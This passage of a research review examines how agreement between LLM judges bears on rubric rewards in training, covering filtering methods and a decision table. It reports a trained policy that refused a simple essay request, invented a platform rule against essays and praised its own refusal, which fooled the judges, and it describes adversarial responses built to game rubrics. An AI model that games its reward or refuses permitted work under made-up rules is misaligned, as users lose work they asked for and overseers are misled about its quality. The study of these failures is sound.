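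The source of the examples may also explain why the essay edits helped and Han and Kim's did not. The example essays had human scores, so the judge could learn something from them about how people applied the rubric. Han and Kim took their examples from responses on which all five judges already agreed, so those examples could show only how the judges themselves read the criterion.

The largest reported gains are in agreement among judges. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes work on content moderation at Cisco. Moderation systems often define a category such as harassment in a sentence or two, but the paper's definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long, with required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. Models from different companies apply the definition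 to real conversations. An AI system then traces their disagreements to particular sections of the definition and drafts changes, and a person accepts, modifies or rejects each one.

For harassing intent, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 24.1 of every 1,000 conversations under a one-paragraph definition and on 1.0 under the full document. Between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus, the disagreement rate fell 57-fold, from 22.9 to 0.4.

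These are raw rates for a rare category, so high agreement was easy to reach. Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 suspicious conversations and 1,000 ordinary ones, then weighted the suspicious ones down to their share of real traffic, 0.88 percent, so they could account for at most 8.8 disagreements per 1,000. At least 15 of the original 24.1 disagreements per 1,000 therefore came from ordinary conversations. The document's exclusions, such as those for fiction and for hostility towards the AI, must have removed nearly all of those 15. If the remaining 1.0 per 1,000 came entirely from suspicious conversations, the two models still disagreed on about 23 of the 200, or 11 percent.

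A long definition also needs a capable judge. GPT-5.4 Nano still disagreed with Opus on harassing intent at a rate of 5.9 per 1,000. Across the three categories tested, 93 percent of its disagreements with Opus were cases that Nano alone flagged, often because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusion that followed. Stronger models can find conflicting passages in the same document. In most of the remaining disagreements between these models that Berlin and Swanda examined by hand, each model cited a different provision.

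He and colleagues improved only the agreement between different readings by a single model. They told Qwen2.5-32B to follow 12 styles of legal interpretation and had a smaller model rewrite five rules until the styles gave more similar verdicts. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly between two options. On 5,000 new conversations, average entropy for the five rules fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. The clearer rulesets that Liao and colleagues tested likewise made one judge more consistent with itself. Neither study measured whether the verdicts moved closer to people's, and He and colleagues say their method does not guarantee that the rewritten rules match the rulemaker's intent.

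A developer can also keep a criterion's wording and tell the judges how to interpret it. When He and colleagues gave five models the same style of interpretation, such as narrow or broad, disagreement usually fell. But few of the styles reduced disagreement on the rule about desiring only humanity's benefit.

### What a more precise criterion can leave out

Judges may agree more about a new criterion because it is easier to meet. One of the initial rules in He and colleagues' paper required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule requires only that a response not "promote or condone" them, and its entropy is 0.027, down from 0.265. Under the first rule, a literal judge would fail a pancake recipe because it does not oppose torture, while a lenient judge would pass it. Both would pass it under the revised rule. The revised rule is probably more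 sensible, and most of the seven people who compared the two saw no substantial shift in meaning. But nearly every ordinary response passes it, so it would rarely affect training, and it no longer rewards a response for speaking against cruelty when the subject comes up.

Berlin and Swanda's first full definition of harassment had a more important omission, because it did not cover invented defamatory claims about politicians. It required a real target, hostile personal intent and sustained targeting, and it excluded political criticism of public figures. When they tested it on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, it wrongly flagged only 1.7 percent of the requests that people considered free of harassment, but it missed 65 percent of those that people labelled as harassment. Of the 26 misses, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians.

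After several rounds of changes, the definition missed 48 percent, and its F1 score against human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.65. The changes were based on disagreements between models, and a person decided on each one, which is close to the division of labour that Han and Kim recommend. There was no control, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of sections mattered.

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, provide a useful checklist for the faults that a rewrite can fix or introduce. Three experts annotated 85 rubrics from five sources and identified eight kinds of failure:

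| Failure | Meaning | Human-written rubrics | Synthetic rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | uses evaluative words with no objective anchor | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | bundles requirements or can't be scored consistently | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | requires a factual check without supplying the facts | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid | grades the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 63% | 20% |
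| Missing criteria | omits an expected requirement | 47% | 37% |
| Hackable | allows a top score without better quality | 0% | 13% |
| Low signal | gives similar scores to responses of different quality | 21% | 40% |
| Redundant criteria | counts the same requirement twice | 26% | 23% |

Human-written rubrics were less often subjective than synthetic ones but much more often misaligned or rigid, which fits the idea that precision has drawbacks. The comparison is rough because, judging by the percentages, there were only 19 human-written and 30 synthetic rubrics, and they came from different tasks. Rewriting a single criterion can likewise make it less subjective but misaligned. If the developer replaced "suits a beginner" with "uses no technical words", the criterion would no longer be subjective and judges would easily agree on it. But it would match Judge B's reading even if the developer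 meant Judge A's.

Agreement between judges may not be a good way to detect even subjective rubrics. Qi and colleagues tried to identify each failure from how often four models agreed about which of two responses was better under a rubric. Their method detected subjective rubrics with an F1 of 0.84. But about three quarters of the rubrics in the table were subjective, and if the test set was similar, labelling every rubric subjective would have scored about the same. Agreement on whole rubrics can also hide disagreement about single criteria, so this result does not directly test the clause-by-clause method.

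One way to look for omissions is to write bad responses that the new criteria would pass. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France. A response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, and two judges would have no reason to disagree about it. In the paper's method, one model writes flawed responses that satisfy the whole rubric, another revises the rubric to catch the flaw, and a third checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. On average over nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics favoured the response the benchmark marks as better 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics a model wrote in one step.

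Roy and colleagues tested whether a similar repair made criteria harder to exploit, and also measured its effect on agreement. They had one model write responses that tried to score highly while violating the intent of a criterion, and a second model confirmed which attempts succeeded. They accepted an edit only if it reduced the number of successful attacks without lowering the judges' reliability by more than a set amount. The attacks' success rate fell from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, while alpha fell from 0.531 to 0.519. If they had measured only agreement, the repair would have looked slightly harmful.

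## Using agreement to decide what a model is trained on

A criterion is useful for training only if the judge applies it consistently and it distinguishes between the policy's responses. Agreement between judges is evidence of consistency, but it doesn't show that the criterion distinguishes between responses. If every response passes, the judges agree completely, but the policy learns nothing from the criterion because all its responses get the same score.

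### Steadiness and discrimination

Suppose one judge gives five verdicts on each of four answers to "Why does ice float?" under four criteria:

| Criterion | Passes out of five, responses 1 to 4 | Variance of the four averages | Noise left in the averages | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that water expands | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 100% |
| Gives an everyday example | 1, 5, 1, 4 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 82% |
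| Is engaging | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0% |
| Is in English | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The noise comes from verdicts that differ on the same response. If a response gets n passes out of K verdicts, the estimated variance of a single verdict on it is n(K − n) / (K(K − 1)). Averaging this over the responses and dividing by K gives the noise variance left in the responses' average verdicts. The stable share is the fraction of the variance between those average verdicts that isn't noise.

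If the judge gave only one verdict per response, it might find responses 1 and 3 engaging and the other two not. The criterion about engagement would then look as informative as the one about water expanding, and the difference would show only if the judge assessed each response repeatedly.

The criterion about English is useless here but almost harmless. It adds the same amount to every reward and affects the scale of the rewards, but GRPO cancels both effects, so the main drawback is the judge calls it requires.

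A group of responses provides no training signal when every criterion in the rubric scores them all the same. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that this happened because the policy had learned to satisfy every criterion, and almost never because the rubric rejected every response. A criterion that is informative early in training can therefore become useless later.

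*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures tied rewards by the share of response pairs within a group that get the same reward, and by the share of groups in which all the rewards are equal. If six of eight responses pass a rubric's only criterion, 16 of the 28 pairs (57 percent) are tied.

### Filtering out noise with repeated verdicts

*RAR²*, the source of the one-half rule mentioned earlier, applies this reasoning during training. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, have a judge give five verdicts on each of 16 responses to a prompt, under every criterion. They assume that the judge has some fixed probability q of passing each response. The variance of a single verdict then has two parts:

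variance of a verdict = variance of q between responses + average of q(1 − q)

The variance of q reflects stable differences between responses, and the average of q(1 − q) is the judge's noise. Let φ be the stable part as a share of the total. It is also the correlation between two verdicts on the same response. Since averaging K verdicts divides only the noise by K, the stable share of the average is

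φ / (φ + (1 − φ)/K) = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

If φ is 0.2, a single verdict is four-fifths noise. The stable share rises to 0.43 with three verdicts and to 1 / 1.8, or 0.56, with five, so five verdicts are enough to put it above the threshold of one half.

Sixteen responses are too few to measure φ precisely, so Yin and colleagues calculate the probability, given the verdicts, that the stable share is at least one half. They drop the criterion for that group of responses if the probability is below 0.55. Under their starting assumption, the probability is about 0.48 before any verdicts, so a criterion with no evidence either way would fail. To prevent that, they keep a criterion whenever the evidence is insufficient. They also keep every criterion with a weight of 8 or more, and keep the whole rubric if the filter would otherwise remove every criterion.

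They trained two Qwen3 models with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and tested them on medical, financial, legal and other professional tasks. Compared with ordinary rubric rewards, the filter raised the smaller model's average score from 30.6 to 33.7 and the larger model's from 43.9 to 47.5. The ordinary rewards were also averaged over repeated verdicts, so the gain did not come from extra judge calls. POW3R, an existing method that favours criteria on which responses differ but does not account for steadiness, reached 32.1 and 45.6.

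On HealthBench, more than 40 percent of the signals from criteria were unstable, meaning roughly that the judge contradicted itself on more than a quarter of the responses. The filter drops far fewer than 40 percent, because a noisy criterion can still pass if the responses differ enough. Newer judges are also inconsistent. When Yin and colleagues had three models grade 100 fixed responses four times each, the total score was identical in all four runs for 76 percent of responses with GPT-6 Astra, 62 percent with Claude Opus 5 and 40 percent with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash.

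Greedy decoding (running the judge at temperature 0) made the verdicts steadier, but it lowered agreement with experts by more than 15 percent compared with sampling at high reasoning effort.

The strictness of the filter matters a great deal. These are the smaller model's scores on HealthBench:

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2 |
| Required probability 0.40 (drops 1.6% of criteria) | 46.7 |
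| Required probability 0.55 | 49.7 |
| Required probability 0.70 (drops 25.8% of criteria) | 44.6 |
| Simple variance calculation, as in the first table | 48.7 |
| Random removal | 43.1 |

The simple calculation achieved most of the gain, so a developer can try the idea without the full statistical model. Random removal did worse than no filter, but the comparison is not quite fair to random removal because it dropped the same criteria for a prompt throughout training, so the policy never learned from them. RAR² filters the criteria separately for each group of responses.

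### What the expert agreement figure shows

Yin and colleagues also report that RAR²'s decisions matched those of human experts more than 95 percent of the time. That figure includes dropped items, which count as matches only if the experts dropped them too. Excluding these items would have inflated it. On PRBench, a set of financial and legal tasks, agreement with GPT-OSS-120B as judge was 95.9 percent, made up of 26.8 percent of items that both sides passed, 55.4 percent that both failed and 13.6 percent that both dropped.

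Even so, the filter can't explain the whole improvement. The judge and the experts gave opposite verdicts on 27.8 percent of the items without the filter and 1.8 percent with it, a fall of 26 points. But RAR² dropped only 15 percent of the items, and dropping some items doesn't change the verdicts on the rest, so at least 11 points of the fall must have another cause.

The share of items that the experts wanted to drop also varied with the judge, from 12.6 to 14.6 percent, even though all four judges graded the same items. If the experts could see each judge's decisions while labelling, that might explain both oddities, and it would inflate the agreement.

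A blind comparison by experts provides better evidence than the benchmark scores above. GPT-OSS-120B also produced those scores, so a policy that had learned what that judge rates highly could have scored well. The experts compared 100 pairs of responses from each of two benchmarks, without knowing which method had trained which model. They preferred the RAR² model's response to the other model's by 72 to 9 in the medical pairs and by 79 to 18 in the financial and legal pairs.

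### Why one judge cannot reveal a split in readings

RAR² repeats one judge, so it detects noise but not a split in readings. Suppose Judges A and B each give five verdicts under "suits a beginner":

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A's passes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Judge B's passes | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% |

RAR² would keep the criterion with either judge, although the two judges' verdicts are uncorrelated. Pooling the ten verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because responses 1 and 2 would each have five passes out of ten, which looks the same as a judge guessing. The developer should calculate the stable share for each judge separately and then compare their averages, as with self-agreement earlier.

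### Filters that use several judges

Three other methods do compare judges, but researchers have tested only one of them, RaRE, by training a model. The evidence for the other two, CalibratedRubric and the filters in the Prosa benchmark, comes only from evaluation.

Liu and colleagues, who ran the comparison of five training judges described at the start, use disagreement to drop responses rather than criteria. In their method, RaRE, two judges rate each response from 1 to 5 against the whole rubric. If the ratings differ by more than a set amount (1.2 points in the medical runs), RaRE replaces that response's reward with the average of the others in its group, so the response has no effect on the policy.

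For the remaining responses, RaRE gives more weight to the more confident judge. Each judge assigns a probability to every possible rating, and RaRE sets the judge's weight to 1 / (1 + variance), using the variance of that distribution. Suppose one judge assigns a 50% probability to 3 and 50% to 5, while the other assigns 100% to 3. The first judge has an average rating of 4, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The second has an average rating of 3, a variance of 0 and a weight of 1. The combined rating is (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 1.5, or about 3.33, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

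On HealthBench, the full method scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. Training on the plain average of scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave only 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training on each judge alone. On a set of hard science questions, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant.

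It is less clear how much of the medical gain comes from dropping responses. Liu and colleagues call the filter their most effective component, but when GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and the second judge was used only to filter, the score rose by just 0.3 points out of 100. Adding the filter to the Gemini and DeepSeek average raised its score to 0.347, above DeepSeek alone. But GPT-4o-mini graded those tests, and when a model from another family regraded the same responses, DeepSeek alone scored higher. The full method ranked first under both graders.

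The results also vary erratically with the cut-off. On a subset of HealthBench, the score was 0.314 with no responses dropped, 0.273 with 2 percent dropped, 0.330 with 5 percent dropped, and 0.251 with 14 percent dropped. It is hard to see why removing 2 percent of responses would lower the score so much. Chance differences between training runs probably contributed, and the published margins of error don't include those because they come from resampling the test prompts.

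CalibratedRubric drops criteria. Chen and colleagues count the responses on which all the judges agree and score each criterion as

(1 + agreements) / (2 + trials)

If three judges agree on seven of eight responses, the score is (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.80. The added 1 and 2 pull scores from small samples towards one half, so a criterion with one agreement in one trial scores 0.67. The score does not correct for chance. Three judges that each passed 95 percent of responses at random would agree on 86 percent of them, which in a large sample would clear the strictest cut-off of 0.80.

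In a separate step, Chen and colleagues select criteria that distinguish between systems. They discard those on which every system gets the same result, then repeatedly add the one that provides the most new information about how the systems differ. On one set of financial tasks, 49 criteria chosen this way ranked the systems as well as 131 randomly chosen criteria did.

The agreement score was much worse at predicting how well the judges matched the reference labels when people supplied those labels. On two sets of financial tasks with reference labels from language models, a criterion's score had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.59 with how well the judges matched the labels. On legal tasks with human labels, the correlation was 0.13. Filtering still improved overall agreement with people on the legal tasks, as reported earlier, but the score was a poor guide to which individual criteria the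 judges would get right.

In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) filtered the criteria of a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese conversations, using responses from 16 models and verdicts from three judges. They removed criteria that every model passed, that every model failed, or that the two best models failed and the worst one passed. They also removed criteria on which a judge changed its verdict across three runs at temperature 0. In all, they removed 4,512 of the 12,920 criteria (34.9 percent).

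All three judges gave the same verdict 87.6 percent of the time before filtering and 83.8 percent after. These figures imply that the judges were unanimous on about 95 percent of verdicts under the discarded criteria. A filter based on agreement alone would have kept many of the criteria that least distinguished the models.

The average gap between neighbouring models grew by 47 percent, from 2.22 to 3.26 points, mostly because the differences were divided by fewer criteria. That alone would have widened the gaps by 54 percent if every discarded criterion had been one that all the models passed or all failed. Malaquias Junior and colleagues suggest that the criteria could also serve as a training reward. But GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which would cancel that kind of widening, so the result gives little reason to expect better training.

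### What a judge's test scores fail to predict

Agreement measured before training can also be a poor guide to what happens during training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta, 2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. The researchers measured each judge's alpha with the standard, trained policies using the judges, and then used the standard to grade those policies.

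| Training judge | Alpha with the standard | Standard's scores for the policies late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 0.851 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the standard's reasoning | 0.859 | rose |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the standard's reasoning | 0.893 | rose |

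The judge with the highest alpha trained policies that exploited its errors, while a judge with an alpha of 0.859 trained policies that the standard scored highly. The two 4B judges had almost the same alpha but opposite results. In every case, the training judge eventually gave the policies nearly full marks.

The policies that the standard scored highly were not good either. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, one refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy in all of them. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a popular benchmark, where this small Llama model beat the baseline about 90 percent of the time in creative writing. Both judges and the standard wrongly agreed that the responses were good.

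Alpha probably failed to predict this because Liu, Yu and colleagues measured it on 738 ordinary examples, none of which would have resembled the strange responses that the policies later learned to write. Test scores can also understate how useful a judge is for training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training judges, cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies.

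A developer therefore needs a warning during training that doesn't depend on the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that uses no judge at all. They sample responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. With a weak training judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where scores from a stronger panel of judges peaked. The weak judge's scores kept rising. A developer can use the gap to tell when to stop training, but not whether the rubric contains the right criteria.

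### The objection that filtering favours what is easy to check

Judges tend to agree more about criteria that are easy to check, so a filter based on agreement may keep those and discard important ones that are harder to check. For example, dropping "suits a beginner" from the ice rubric raises the share of the reward that depends on "water expands" from 50 to 77 percent, and training no longer rewards the policy for fitting its answer to the reader.

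Rubrics can favor easily checked criteria even without a filter. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy using a strong judge that agreed with their panel on 92 percent of verdicts. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4 percent of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers*. The trained policy improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that check whether something is present, while its factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. This evidence is only correlational, but a filter that removed the less checkable criteria would probably make the imbalance worse.

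Dropping responses has a similar drawback. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs with RaRE, a rubric required the response to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The response argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 out of 5 and a DeepSeek model rated it 1.96, so the filter removed it and the policy didn't receive the penalty the response deserved. Liu and colleagues warn that their filter may exclude cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses. Such cases may be common, because GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6 percent of the dropped cases across four runs. Its leniency therefore determined most of what was excluded from the policy's training.

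Prosa excludes criteria that the best models fail and the worst model passes. Some of these criteria may be faulty, but others may capture something that strong models do badly, such as keeping an answer short, and a developer training a strong model would want to keep those.

The usual reply is to protect some criteria from the filter, as RAR² does for those with a weight of 8 or more. Its rule also doesn't penalise very high or low pass rates, so a criterion for a rare but serious failure can be kept if the judge identifies that failure consistently. Yin and colleagues tested their models on the full rubrics, including criteria the filter had dropped in training. The overall gains therefore didn't come from leaving those criteria out of the test, though scores on a few contested ones could still have fallen while the average rose.

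Protecting a criterion keeps it in the reward but doesn't make it clearer, and a heavy weight amplifies any noise or misreading. Protected criteria are therefore the ones most worth rewriting or asking people about. The weights also have to be right, because a criterion that judges disagree on gets no protection if its weight is 5.

Another option is to keep every criterion but change the weights. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, estimate how sharply each criterion distinguishes good responses from bad ones and use these estimates in calculating the reward. In training, this beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points on average and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science. So informative criteria need not be the easy ones. But the method assumes that all the criteria in a rubric reflect one underlying quality.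 If most of them reward completeness, a criterion for brevity could look uninformative because it measures something else.

### Choosing what to do with a criterion

Dropping a criterion usually does less damage than training on one that is judged backwards. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which reversed rubrics cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics lowered it only gradually. So a developer who suspects that the judges are applying a criterion backwards should remove it from the reward until the question is settled. A criterion that is only noisy can stay in if averaging leaves enough signal.

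The more important a criterion is, the more effort a developer should put into it before giving up on it. Removing a minor point about formatting does little harm. But a developer can't leave out how an AI should respond to suicidal thoughts, which the psychiatrists disagreed about, and no choice of judge or wording would settle that disagreement.

To use the table, a developer needs repeated verdicts from two judges and a small set of human labels. The developer needs to revisit the decisions as the policy changes.

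| What the developer finds | Decision | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges are steady and agree with each other and with people, and responses to the same prompt get different verdicts | Keep | Repeat the test on responses from later in training |
| Both judges are steady but follow different readings, and the developer knows which one is right | Rewrite | Test the new wording on fresh responses, against human labels |
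| The judges agree with each other but not with people | Rewrite, or change the judges | Check whether people are applying the criterion as written |
| The judges share a reading but make different mistakes, and neither is clearly better | Average over judges | Check that the average matches people better than either judge alone |
| A judge is unsteady, but stable differences between responses remain after averaging | Keep, averaging repeated verdicts | Use about five verdicts per response, and confirm the reading with a second judge |
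| People who know the subject disagree about the right standard | Send to humans | Leave it out of the automatic reward until someone with authority has chosen a standard |
| Every response passes | Drop for now, unless a failure would be serious | Test again when the policy or the prompts change |
| Noise still outweighs the stable differences after averaging and rewriting | Drop if minor, send to humans if important | Check that the remaining criteria don't all reward the same thing |
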